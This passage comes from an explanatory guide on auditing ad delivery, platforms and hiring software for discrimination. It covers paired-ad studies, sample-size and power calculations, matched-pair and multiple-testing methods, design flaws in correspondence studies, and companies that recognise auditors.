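Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of women for each ad, *s* is the share for both ads together, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of appearances. The shares are 54.5% for Instacart and 49.2% for Domino's, which gives a z of about 1.6. That is below 1.96, the value of z at the usual 5% threshold. (LinkedIn hides the county when two or fewer people there saw the ad, so these figures leave out over 40% of appearances.)

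The researchers tested ads for three pairs of jobs on three audiences, which gave nine comparisons per platform. Facebook's delivery differed significantly by sex in all nine, in line with the sex makeup of the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, one of the nine differences was just large enough to be statistically significant. Even if LinkedIn treated every pair equally, there would be about a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of at least one significant result.

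In those tests, the researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to apply. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained in at least two of the three audiences for each job. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore seems to account for part of the difference and Facebook's delivery for the rest. The researchers couldn't tell from the audit how Facebook's software produced the difference. It may have learned from who clicked on similar ads, or responded to the company logos in some of them.

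Two European equality bodies have since ruled against the way Facebook delivers job ads. Dotto, writing for CNN, reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided in February 2025 that the delivery system reinforced gender stereotypes. CNN had earlier published findings on these ads from Global Witness, a campaign group. In October, a French rights watchdog ruled that the system amounted to indirect sex discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Meta, which owns Facebook, disputes the ruling.

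Auditors can also use paired ads to check a company's remedy. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads, Meta introduced a system that adjusts bids to bring the mix of people who see an ad closer to the mix of those eligible to see it. It later extended the system to job and credit ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the same ads with and without the system. It reduced the imbalance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw an ad for the same money. The settlement's official reviewer could not have discovered this, because the reviewer runs no ads and the figures Meta supplies for review don't include costs. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) applied the paired method to education ads, which Meta's system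 did not cover.

### Testing Twitter's explanation

If a company has offered an explanation, the auditor can test whether the data fit it. In 2018, a change to Twitter's search suggestions brought accusations that the company was hiding prominent Republicans. ITPro's *Twitter: ‘We do not shadow ban’* reports that Twitter denied shadow banning, which means making a user's posts or profile harder to find without telling them. The company sometimes blamed bugs for the restrictions that users noticed.

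*Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020), by Le Merrer and colleagues, examined more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for signs of restricted visibility. To test whether a bug could explain the restrictions, the researchers assumed that it would affect every user with the same probability, regardless of who else it affected. Restricted accounts should then be scattered across the network. If a bug affected 2% of users in this way, someone with 50 contacts would have one restricted contact on average, and the chance of having ten or more would be about one in 20 million.

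The restricted accounts were clustered among people who interacted with each other, so the researchers rejected the explanation that a bug had hit accounts at random. But real bugs often don't affect accounts at random. A faulty spam filter might wrongly flag everyone who shared a certain link, and people who share the same link often know each other. A deliberate policy against networks of spam accounts would also produce clusters. The study makes a random glitch very unlikely, but it doesn't show that Twitter was hiding people for their opinions.

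### Invented users, real users and AI agents

Real people have years of searches and purchases that an invented account lacks. Hannak and colleagues studied both. They paid 300 people a dollar each to run searches through a server that simultaneously sent the same search from two control browsers with no history. In one case the real user saw a hotel at $633 and both controls saw it at $565. The researchers found signs of personalisation for real users on nine of the 16 sites, but their tests with invented accounts could not explain all of it. At Sears and the electronics retailer Newegg, for example, something about the real users affected their results, and none of the traits the researchers gave their invented accounts reproduced the effect.

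Auditors can therefore use volunteers to find differences and sock puppets to explain them. In *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013), Mikians and colleagues had volunteers install a browser extension that compared prices from several places at nearly the same moment, then concentrated on the retailers whose prices varied most.

The volunteers in the Instacart price study came largely from Consumer Reports' members and More Perfect Union's followers, and most had to manage a video call, a shopping app and screenshots for an hour. This selection doesn't undermine the finding that two of them saw different prices for the same eggs, but it makes it hard to estimate what share of all customers see high prices. If Instacart had charged higher prices to less experienced internet users, the study would have included few of the people affected.

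Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, warn that sock puppets (invented accounts) become less realistic after the first few interactions of an audit. These accounts can also be expensive if each needs its own phone number. Using them, or collecting data automatically from volunteers, may break a site's terms of service, and a platform that recognises the testers may block them or treat them differently. Where the law gives researchers access to a platform's own data, that data can fill some of the gaps.

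AI agents could make invented users more lifelike. A conventional sock puppet runs a script that, for example, watches every video with "football" in the title. An agent built on a large language model can choose what a football fan would open on a page, including a video about a player not listed in any script. It can also keep working when the site moves a button, a change that often breaks scripts.

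Agents add a new source of noise because two agents with the same instructions may click on different things, and a recommendation system can magnify a small early difference. Differences within a control pair therefore reflect inconsistency in both the agents and the platform. Random assignment still works as long as the auditor counts each account as one observation, no matter how many videos it watches.

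The instructions can cause a more serious problem. Suppose an auditor tells one agent to behave like a woman of 60 and another like a man of 20, and the platform shows them different job ads. The platform may have used the age and sex on their profiles, or only what they clicked on. To test the profile alone, the auditor should give both agents the same instructions and change only the profile. Testing the effect of clicks requires matching profiles and different instructions. Even then, the agent's clicks reflect a language model's idea of how a 60-year-old woman browses, which the auditor would need to check against the browsing of real women of that age.

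## How many tests an audit needs

A test account can record hundreds of ads or prices in a day, but a job application gets at most one callback and usually none. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a large US résumé audit, about 15% of applications got a callback, from 5% in business and financial jobs to 25% in sales. When callbacks are this scarce, one set of applications can easily come out a few percentage points ahead of another by chance. An auditor therefore needs to work out in advance how many applications it will take to tell a real difference from chance.

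### Comparing two callback rates

Suppose an auditor sends *n* applications of one version and *n* of another, each to a different employer. If the true callback rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the observed gap between them has this standard error:

SE = √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*]

At the usual 5% significance level, the auditor reports a difference only if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that size, the observed gap would fall short about half the time, so the test would have only 50% power. Most researchers aim for 80%. An estimate lands more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20% of the time, so the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₂ equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for *n* gives the number of applications in each group:

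*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

To distinguish a 25% callback rate from a 23% one, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.0004, or roughly 7,200 applications per group and more than 14,000 in total. The factor 7.85 is the square of a number that rounds to 2.80.

The size of the gap affects the required sample most because the formula divides by its square. Distinguishing 25% from 24% would take about 29,000 applications per group, four times as many as a two-point gap requires. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the sample by only about a third.

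An audit also needs more applications when callbacks are rare. If a trait reduces callbacks by a fifth, the rate falls from 25% to 20% in sales but only from 5% to 4% in business and finance. Detecting the drop takes about 1,100 applications per group in sales and 6,700 in business and finance.

Before seeing any results, the auditor has to choose how small a gap in callback rates the audit should be able to detect. A small pilot study is a poor guide. With 100 applications per group and callback rates near 15%, the estimated gap has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. It is safer to plan for the smallest gap that would matter.

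### Matched pairs and McNemar's test

Sending both versions to the same employer can reduce these numbers a great deal. Suppose 1,000 employers each receive one application of version A and one of version B, with these invented results:

| | B gets a callback | B gets none |
|---|---|---|
| **A gets a callback** | 170 | 80 |
| **A gets none** | 60 | 690 |

Version A has a callback rate of 25% and version B 23%, as in the earlier example. McNemar's test uses only the 140 employers who answered the two versions differently, which statisticians call discordant pairs. If the version made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour A or B. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

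(80 − 60)² ÷ (80 + 60) = 2.86

This is below 3.84, the 5% threshold, so 1,000 pairs are not enough here. If *a* and *b* are the shares of all pairs that favour each version, the number of pairs for 80% power is approximately:

number of pairs = 7.85 × (*a* + *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

If 8% of pairs favour A and 6% favour B, a paired audit needs about 2,750 pairs, or 5,500 applications. An audit using separate groups needs more than 14,000 applications.

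How much pairing reduces the number of tests depends on how often an employer gives both applications the same answer. According to its manual page, Stata's sample-size command *power pairedproportions* accepts either the two discordant shares (pairs where only the first or only the second application gets a callback) or the two callback rates and the correlation between paired answers. If the answers were unrelated, 36.5% of pairs would be discordant, and the auditor would need about 7,200 pairs, no fewer than without pairing.

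### Several applications to one employer

A real employer does tend to treat its applications alike. Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, reanalysed a US experiment by Nunley and colleagues that sent four résumés to each of 2,305 jobs for recent graduates. The chance of a callback for an applicant with a distinctively white name averaged 17.7%, but its standard deviation across jobs was 30.8 percentage points. Employers called back almost nobody for many of the jobs and almost everyone for some.

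A second application to the same job therefore often repeats what the first one showed. The correlation between the answers, ρ, is the variance of the callback probability across jobs divided by *p*(1 − *p*). In the Nunley experiment, this is 0.308² ÷ (0.177 × 0.823), or about 0.65. When an auditor sends *m* applications of the same version to one job, they are worth this many sent to different jobs:

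effective number = *m* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Four applications provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would provide only about as much as 1.5. An auditor who treats all four as independent will find statistically significant differences far too often.

Most of this loss disappears if each job receives equal numbers of both versions, because the employer's general tendency to reply then cancels out of the comparison. Some loss remains because the effect of the version can vary between jobs. In Kline and Walters's estimates, the gap between white and Black callback rates had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points across jobs. With that much variation, four pairs sent to one job measure the average gap about as precisely as three pairs sent to different jobs.

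Shared software creates larger clusters. If 400 employers all use the same four suppliers, an auditor who tests them may learn how just four tools behave. The results would still describe those 400 employers, but they would be weak evidence of what a fifth supplier's tool would do.

### When only some employers use software

An audit that looks for automation also has to allow for dilution, because a probe such as a hidden job posting affects only the employers whose software reads it. If the probe raises their callback rate from 10% to 15%, the formula for two separate groups gives:

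| Employers whose software reads the probe | Average callback rate with the probe | Applications needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 680 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 2,500 |
| 30% | 11.5% | 6,700 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 58,000 |

The number of applications an audit needs rises roughly with the square of the dilution. When the share falls from 100% to 30%, the average effect is 3.3 times smaller and the audit needs about ten times as many. Matched pairs would lower every number in the last column, but the numbers would still rise about as steeply.

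Jobs that reply to nobody dilute the result in the same way. *Adaptive Correspondence Experiments* (Avivi, Kline and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 53% of the jobs in the Nunley experiment had less than a 1% chance of calling back a white applicant. Some employers may have already filled the vacancy or never read the applications. A probe can't reveal how these employers screen people, but the auditor has still sent each of them an application.

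### What a null result means

Suppose an auditor assumes that all employers use software, sends 680 applications per group, and finds no significant difference. If 30% of employers use it, the audit had only about a 14% chance of detecting the effect, so the null result is weak evidence about whether automation is common.

A significant result from such a small audit would also be misleading, because the observed gap would have to be at least 3.3 points to reach significance, more than twice the true average of 1.5. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide from a network of social scientists, explains that significant estimates from underpowered studies are generally probably too large.

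Even a big audit measures only the product of two unknowns: the share of employers whose software reads the probe and the size of the probe's effect at those employers. An average rise of 1.5 points could come from a five-point effect at 30% of employers or a 15-point effect at 10%. A null result could likewise mean that few employers use such software or that the probe barely affects it.

The auditor can still rule out some combinations of probe strength and software use. If 6,700 applications per group produce identical callback rates of 10%, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from about −1 to +1 point. If the probe adds five points to the callback rate wherever software reads it, the upper end of that interval implies that at most about 20% of employers use such software. If the probe adds only two points, the limit is about 50%. To know which limit applies, the auditor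 needs to measure the probe's strength separately, for example by running test applications through a copy of a common screening tool. That measurement is only a guide, since employers may use other tools or settings.

### Judging a single employer

A regulator deciding whom to investigate needs to know about particular employers. Four applications to a job provide little evidence on their own, so Kline and Walters also use the results from all the other jobs in the experiment.

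They treat each application as a toss of a weighted coin. A job has one probability of calling back a white applicant, *p*w, and another for a Black applicant, *p*b, and it discriminates if the two differ. The number of callbacks for each group then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses. If a job receives two applications from each group, the probability that it calls back both white applicants and neither Black applicant is:

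P(2 white, 0 Black) = *p*w² × (1 − *p*b)²

Different jobs have different pairs of probabilities, so the pattern across the whole experiment is a mixture of many binomial distributions. The mixture contains information that no single job can provide. If no job discriminated, lopsided results would favour each group equally often, and an excess of results favouring white applicants shows that some jobs do discriminate. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a job with a certain pattern discriminates:

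P(discriminates | pattern) = share of jobs that discriminate × P(pattern | discriminates) ÷ P(pattern)

Suppose, as an invented example, that an audit sends two white and two Black applicants to each job. Employers discriminate when filling 17% of the jobs, calling back half of white applicants and 2% of Black applicants. For the other 83%, they call back half of everyone. Both white applicants and neither Black applicant will get callbacks 24% of the time where employers discriminate and 6.25% of the time where they don't. Among jobs with this result, the share where employers discriminate is 0.17 × 0.24 ÷ (0.17 × 0.24 + 0.83 × 0.0625), or about 44%.

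In real data the pattern is stronger evidence of discrimination, because many employers call back nearly everyone or nearly no one, and a fair employer like that would rarely produce the pattern by chance. Kline and Walters (2021) report in *Reasonable Doubt*, the published version of the study, that at least 85% of jobs with this pattern in the Nunley experiment involved discrimination. They obtained this lower bound by searching all the distributions of callback probabilities that fit the observed results for the one with the least discrimination.

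They also fitted a simpler model with two types of job, one that discriminates and one that doesn't. With it they estimated that 17% of all jobs discriminate, and 62% of those with the two-to-nothing pattern. The 62% is well below the supposed minimum of 85% from the same data. That minimum was calculated by treating the estimated callback patterns as exact, while the two-type model smooths them, so a regulator should treat both the 62% and the 85% as approximate.

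Kline and Walters used the two-type model to work out how well a regulator could identify discriminating jobs. With two applications from each group, almost no job reaches an 80% probability of discriminating, so a regulator who required that threshold would accuse hardly anyone. With five applications from each group, a regulator would detect 7% to 10% of discriminating jobs and wrongly flag fewer than 0.2% of the others. The 10% figure comes from a test that deliberately gives the Black applicants strong résumés and the white applicants weak ones.

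In a market of 10,000 jobs, 1,700 of them discriminatory, a test with a 7.5% detection rate would catch about 130. It would wrongly flag fewer than 17 of the 8,300 fair jobs. Most of the accusations would be right, but the regulator would miss more than 1,500 discriminatory jobs, so passing the test is very weak evidence that an employer treats people equally.

The calculation also assumes that the regulator already knows the mixture of jobs in the market, which would take a large earlier experiment. Without that knowledge, ten applications to one employer would show much less.

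### Sorting employers into automated and not automated

An auditor could try the same approach to detect automation. The auditor would send each employer some applications with a probe and some without, then use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely the employer is to use software that reacts to the probe.

A weak probe makes it impractical to tell whether a particular employer is automated. Suppose 30% of employers are automated, the probe raises the callback rate from 10% to 15% only at those employers, and each employer gets five applications with the probe. Even if all five got callbacks, which would almost never happen, the probability that the employer is automated would rise from 30% to only 76%. Reaching 80% for a typical automated employer would take about 180 such applications.

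A probe that raised the callback rate from 10% to 60% would work much better. Three or more callbacks out of five would put the probability that an employer is automated at 95% or higher. Flagging employers at that threshold would catch 68% of the automated ones and wrongly flag 0.9% of the rest. Kline and Walters could classify some jobs with few applications because the discrimination they found was similarly severe. In their two-type model, the odds of a callback at a discriminating job were more than 50 times higher for white applicants. Nobody has shown that a hidden job posting has an effect close to that size.

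Even with a strong probe, the model would suit automation less well than discrimination. Kline and Walters define discrimination as a difference in callback probabilities, so callbacks measure it directly. Callbacks only indirectly indicate whether a person or software made the decision. The model would therefore put a recruiter whose database search picks up hidden keywords in the "automated" group, and a firm whose software strips out hidden text in the "non-automated" group.

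Many employers fit neither type. One is the employer in the ICO's example, whose manager gave only the green candidates a proper review. Software may also react to a probe in either direction, whereas Kline and Walters could assume that discrimination in the Nunley data went only one way.

Independence between applications is the assumption most likely to fail. In an experiment in Mexico City that sent eight applications to each job, Kline and Walters found no clear sign that callbacks became rarer among the later applications, as they would have if employers had stopped calling after finding a few good candidates or had noticed the test partway through. But if a fixed-rule program gives five identical answers, the binomial formula would count them as five pieces of evidence when they are only one. Varying the applications helps, although the auditor's own applications would then compete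 with each other if the tool ranks applicants.

### Testing many employers at once

An auditor who tests 100 employers at the 5% level should expect about five false positives even if none uses software. To keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, the auditor can apply the Bonferroni correction and test each employer at the 0.05% level. Reaching 80% power then takes about 2.4 times as many applications per employer.

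A less demanding aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are false. An ordinary 5% test doesn't limit it. If 30 of the 100 employers are automated, a test with 80% power will on average correctly flag 24 of them and wrongly flag 3.5 others, so about 13% of the accusations are false. If only five are automated, it will correctly flag four and wrongly flag nearly five, so more than half the accusations are false.

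The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a standard remedy in 1995. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit, which is its rank multiplied by the permitted rate and divided by the number of tests. With 100 employers and a permitted rate of 5%, the start of the list might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
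| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.0025 |

The auditor finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that employer and all those above it. If every later p-value exceeds its limit, the auditor flags four employers. The Bonferroni correction would apply the first limit, 0.0005, to every employer and flag only one.

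*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, a large résumé study by Kline, Rose and Walters, limited the false discovery rate to 5% and flagged 23 of 108 companies. On average, at least 22 of those flags should be correct. The list is good enough for a regulator choosing whom to investigate, because an investigation can clear a wrongly flagged company. If a newspaper printed all 23 names, the one expected error could become a false public accusation, so it may be worth sending the extra applications that the stricter family-wise limit requires.

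### Stopping or redirecting tests early

In a fixed design, many applications go to jobs where the employer will never reply. Avivi and colleagues calculated how much an auditor could save by deciding what to send next after each answer. In their simulations, the auditor can send up to eight applications to each job, choosing the race and quality of each applicant, and can stop or open an investigation at any point.

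The best strategy starts with strong white applicants, to find out whether anyone gets a callback. At about 72% of jobs, none of the first three applicants does, and the auditor gives up on those jobs. Giving up on them saves 45% of the maximum number of applications. If a white applicant gets a callback, the auditor switches to strong Black applicants. A callback for one of them makes serious discrimination less likely, so the auditor often stops soon afterwards. If one white applicant gets a callback and then two Black applicants don't, the probability of discrimination is still only about 19%, so the auditor sends another.

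This strategy used fewer than three applications per job on average and found about 14.5% of discriminating jobs. The fixed design used eight per job to find about the same share. With one plausible set of costs, the auditor investigated 3.5% of jobs. Roughly 30% of those did not discriminate, compared with 79% of all jobs in the model.

These are simulations that assume the auditor has learned the mixture of jobs from a pilot study and that the mixture stays the same. Avivi and colleagues note that it might change during the audit, perhaps because employers react to the enforcement.

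Stopping an audit as soon as a result is significant also raises the risk of a false positive. An auditor who runs an ordinary 5% test after each fifth of the planned sample, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of one. Stricter thresholds designed for repeated checks correct for this. The Bayesian calculation that Avivi and colleagues use doesn't need the correction, but it depends on the model being right.

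An audit for automation could also begin with plain, strong applications and send probes only to employers who reply. This would save a lot of effort, but it could discard the most interesting cases, because an employer whose software rejects nearly everyone looks the same at this stage as one that has filled the vacancy. The results would describe only employers who reply to strong candidates, and would probably understate how many employers use harsh filters.

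### Repeated questions to systems that vary

A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, so an auditor has to ask more than once. If the answers are yes or no, the formula for two rates still works. Suppose a leasing chatbot turns away 60% of people who mention a housing voucher and 20% of those who don't. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.16) ÷ 0.16, or about 20 conversations that mention a voucher and 20 that don't. An exact test designed for small samples would need somewhat more.

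Repeating one pair of messages 20 times shows only how the chatbot responds to that wording. "Do you take Section 8?" might get a refusal where "I have a housing voucher" does not. Repeated conversations with the same wording form a cluster, like several applications to one job, so the auditor should use many wordings, each with and without the mention of a voucher.

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied how many repetitions an audit needs when the result is a number, in this case the number of brands that a language model names when someone asks for recommendations. The answer depends on whether the differences between prompts are large compared with the variation between runs of the same prompt. If V(prompts) and V(runs) are those two variances, the reliability of an average over *n* runs is:

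reliability = V(prompts) ÷ [V(prompts) + V(runs) ÷ *n*]

A reliability of 0.8, a common target, requires *n* = 4 × V(runs) ÷ V(prompts). Żatuchin recommends estimating both variances in a pilot.

One or two runs were enough for 250 questions on different subjects, because the questions produced very different numbers of brands. For five versions of a single question about gifts, the estimated reliability after five runs was only 0.27, which implies that about 54 runs per version are needed. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 0 to 0.52, which is compatible with any number of runs from 18 upwards. An audit that changes one detail of a message is much more like the five versions of the gift question than the 250 different questions, so a small pilot may leave the auditor unsure how many runs to plan.

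Detecting a difference between two prompts also takes more runs than many researchers use. In Żatuchin's simulations, five runs of each prompt had a 15% to 19% chance of detecting a large difference, and reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs of each. All the data come from brand recommendations, and a company Żatuchin is affiliated with sells a product based on the method. Żatuchin also withdrew an earlier recommendation of fixed numbers of runs after finding that the analysis had used synthetic data instead of the real data. The formula for reliability doesn't depend on those data, but the power figures may not apply to a leasing chatbot or a screening tool.

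More runs can't correct for changes in the system during the audit, and a provider can alter how it runs a model without changing the version number. As with the loan quotes, the auditor should send the two kinds of enquiry minutes apart, in random order.

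## Ways a field audit can mislead

Sending more applications reduces chance error but does not fix a flaw in the design. If a flaw makes a gap look five percentage points larger than it is, an audit with 100,000 applications will still overstate the gap by five points, though with a narrower margin of error.

### Equal averages, unequal spread

An employer who reads a résumé also guesses at qualities it doesn't show, such as reliability. In 1993 Heckman and Siegelman showed that these guesses can distort an audit if employers believe that one group varies more than the other, even if they believe that the two groups are equally good on average.

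Suppose an employer interviews every applicant they rate at 60 points or more. The rating is the value of the résumé plus a guess about the applicant's hidden quality. The guesses average zero for both groups of applicants, but their standard deviation is 15 points for group A and 10 for group B. The employer deducts no points for belonging to either group.

| Value of the test résumé | Group A interviewed | Group B interviewed | Apparent result |
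|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 16% | Discrimination against B |
| 60 | 50% | 50% | Equal treatment |
| 70 | 75% | 84% | Discrimination against A |

An applicant with a 50-point résumé passes only if their hidden quality is at least 10 points above average, which is more common in the group that varies more. An applicant with a 70-point résumé fails only if their hidden quality is more than 10 points below average, which is also more common in that group. The result therefore depends on how strong a résumé the auditor wrote. In *Detecting Discrimination* (1998), Heckman plotted this pattern for the same ratio of variances and complained that audit studies rarely report how strong their test applicants are.

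The same flaw can hide real discrimination. If the employer deducted 3.3 points from everyone in group B, 75% of applicants with the 70-point résumé would get an interview in both groups, and the audit would show no difference between them.

### Neumark's correction

The economist Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), showed how to separate the two effects by sending résumés of different quality. The employer who deducts 3.3 points interviews 25% of group A and 9% of group B with the 50-point résumé, and 75% of both with the 70-point one. If hidden quality follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, each rate corresponds to a distance from the threshold, measured in that group's standard deviations:

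| Value of the résumé | Group A | Group B | Group B × ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.67 | −1.33 | −0.89 |
| 70 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.44 |

The better résumé moves group A by 1.33 standard deviations and group B by 2. If the employer values the extra 20 points equally in both groups, group B's standard deviation must be two-thirds of group A's (1.33 ÷ 2). Multiplying group B's figures by two-thirds puts both groups on the same scale, and group B is then lower by about 0.22 of group A's standard deviation in both rows. Group A's standard deviation is 15 points, so this gap equals the 3.3-point deduction.

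The method assumes that employers apply a threshold, that hidden quality is normally distributed, and that employers value qualifications equally in both groups. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If an employer gives Black applicants less credit for a degree, that discrimination could look like a difference in the spread of hidden quality. Neumark offers a partial check: if the groups differ only in spread, the effect of every qualification should be weaker for one group by the same proportion. However, the data can fit this pattern even if the assumption is false.

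Neumark applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, where the usual analysis gives a racial gap of about 3 percentage points. The corrected estimates ranged from 5.4 to 8.6 points, so the original study may have understated discrimination. But each corrected estimate had a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference in spread was not statistically significant.

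In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich reanalysed ten studies that had varied the quality of their applicants. The evidence of discrimination in housing remained, but just over half of the job-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

Some of this reflects lost precision and isn't evidence of equal treatment. In a Canadian study, the estimated penalty for Pakistani applicants barely moved, from 7.3 to 7.6 points, but its standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8. In a Malaysian study, a 15-point gap against Malay applicants became a 24-point gap in their favour. That reversal depends on an implausible estimate that hidden quality varied only about a ninth as much among Malay applicants as among Chinese ones. The reanalysis is a good reason to vary the quality of test résumés, but it doesn't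 show that half of the hiring studies were wrong.

### What a name signals besides race

Most correspondence tests signal race with a name, but names can also suggest social class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, surveyed 11,530 people in the US on 1,000 names. Respondents associated names common among Black and Hispanic people with less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than names common among White people. Respondents who were told each person's education still placed Black names in a lower class, although the gap was much smaller for graduates of Ivy League universities. A callback gap between two names may therefore partly reflect class prejudice.

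Choosing more middle-class names can weaken the signal of race. Gaddis (2017) found that people were less likely to recognise names as Black if highly educated Black mothers favoured them (Jalen, Nia) than if less educated Black mothers did (DaShawn, Tanisha). An auditor who wants a clear signal of race will therefore tend to pick names that also signal class. Names can suggest politics too. *Audit experiments of racial discrimination and the importance of symmetry* (2024) points out that US state legislators who reply less often to Black constituents may be reacting to the party they assume those constituents support.

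People may infer something from a name in a survey without acting on it at work. Butler and Homola tested this in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* with an audit that used many aliases. Crabtree and colleagues cite it as evidence that class signals did not influence the people tested. The question is still open, so an auditor should use many names for each group and vary signs of class separately. Two or three names are not enough, because the ratings in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (2023) vary widely even among names of the same race and gender.

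### Faces and résumés that are too alike

Photographs can signal race without a distinctive name, but they can introduce a similar problem. *LinkedOut* (Simonsohn, 2025) examined an audit that used AI to make 197 pairs of photographs, each showing a Black and a White version of an invented young man. The researchers sent more than 30,000 connection requests on LinkedIn, and the acceptance rate was about 3 percentage points lower for the Black profiles.

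The results for individual pairs ranged from 25 points in favour of the White face to 17 points in favour of the Black one. This spread is about what chance would produce if the true gap were 3 points for every pair. Simonsohn found this surprising, because some of the 197 men should look friendlier or more competent than others. Judging the photographs by eye, he found many of the faces nearly indistinguishable. If the audit had in effect used one Black face and one White face, a difference other than race, such as a warmer smile, could explain the gap. The researchers who ran the audit replied that uniform photographs had some benefits for their purpose.

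Live testers have the same weakness. In Heckman's figures for an audit in Denver, employers favoured the Black tester in one pair in 10 of 53 visits and the white tester in none. With another pair, employers favoured the white tester in 5 of 18 visits and the Black tester in none. Sending either pair out again would mostly have provided more information about those two people.

*Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies* discusses a "limited template problem" for written applications. If every test résumé has the same layout and career history, the results may apply only to applicants with that résumé. Drawing templates at random from a large set avoids this and stops one group from getting the better template.

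### Test applications that affect one another

An employer who receives several test applications may judge each in light of the others. Suppose an auditor sends every employer two applications with white names and two with Black names. Each Black name lowers that applicant's callback rate by 10 points. It also lowers the other three applicants' rates by 2 points each, because the employer thinks less of the whole batch.

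Each white applicant then loses 4 points, 2 for each of the two Black applicants. Each Black applicant loses 10 points directly and 2 because of the other Black applicant, so the measured gap is 8 points instead of 10. If the applicants were instead competing for a few interviews, each Black name might raise the others' chances by 2 points. White applicants would then gain 4 points and Black applicants would lose 8, so the measured gap would be 12.

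Phillips (2017), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities Are Present?*, used seven existing experiments to test whether one application affects the responses to others sent to the same job. In a balanced design, an applicant's race determines the racial mix of the other applicants, so he used features other than race that the researchers had assigned independently. Improving one application raised the response rate of the others by 31% as much as it raised its own. If the effects of race spill over in the same proportion, correcting for this would raise measured racial discrimination by 19% on average.

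An auditor can avoid the problem by sending one application to each job, or by sending several and choosing the version of each independently. This gives up some of the precision of matched pairs, but Phillips's simulations suggest that the loss is small compared with the bias. Phillips also warns that the direction of the bias is hard to predict in practice, so even an auditor who only wants to avoid false accusations cannot safely assume that it will understate discrimination.

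### When the reader is software

Some of these problems are smaller when software evaluates the application. A tool that scores each application separately by a fixed formula isn't affected by the rest of the batch. If two applications differ only in the name and get different scores, the name caused the difference, so unequal spread in hidden quality no longer matters. A tool that never receives the name can't respond to what the name suggests about class, but a language model that reads the whole résumé might, because it may have learned the same associations from human writing.

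The strength of the résumé still matters, since an auditor usually sees only whether an applicant passed. If a tool deducts 3 points for a certain postcode and the cut-off is 60, résumés worth 50 or 70 points will get the same result with either postcode. Only those worth at least 60 but less than 63 points would reveal the deduction. Tools that rank applicants against each other also make interference worse.

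A more serious problem is that software may flag an invented applicant as unusual. A recruiter might ignore a missing online profile and a new email address, but a tool that checks for them might deduct points. Suppose a test résumé is worth 75 points, but the tool deducts 20 because it can't match the applicant to any career history. With the 3-point postcode deduction, the two versions score 55 and 52, and both fail. The auditor concludes that postcode doesn't matter, although the deduction would keep a real applicant with 62 points from getting an interview.

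Drawing attributes at random can also create combinations that real people rarely have, such as a senior accountant whose only certificate is in food hygiene. A model trained on real careers will have had few such examples to learn from, so its score for one may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary applicants. An auditor can reduce the risk by basing test applications on real résumés and including some that ought to succeed. If even the applications that ought to succeed fail every time, the auditor can't conclude that any other attribute is irrelevant.

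### Companies that recognise the auditor

A company that recognises an auditor can show them a fair system and use an unfair one for everyone else. Researchers call this fairwashing. It is easiest when a regulator gets data through an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests from other programs, because the company then knows who is asking.

*On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) analyses a defence in which the regulator queries the company's API and also collects data from its public website while posing as ordinary users. Contradictions between the two sets of data suggest that the company has altered its answers.

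How well a regulator can check a company's API against its website depends on how closely the two are related. If the regulator can work out every API answer from the website, they can expose any false answer they check. But then they don't need the API, because enough website data would answer the audit's question just as accurately. If the website reveals nothing about the API's answers, the regulator has to rely on the API, and the company can invent answers without being caught. So the regulator can fully verify the API only when they don't need it. Between these extremes, website data may settle the audit's question without confirming every API answer.

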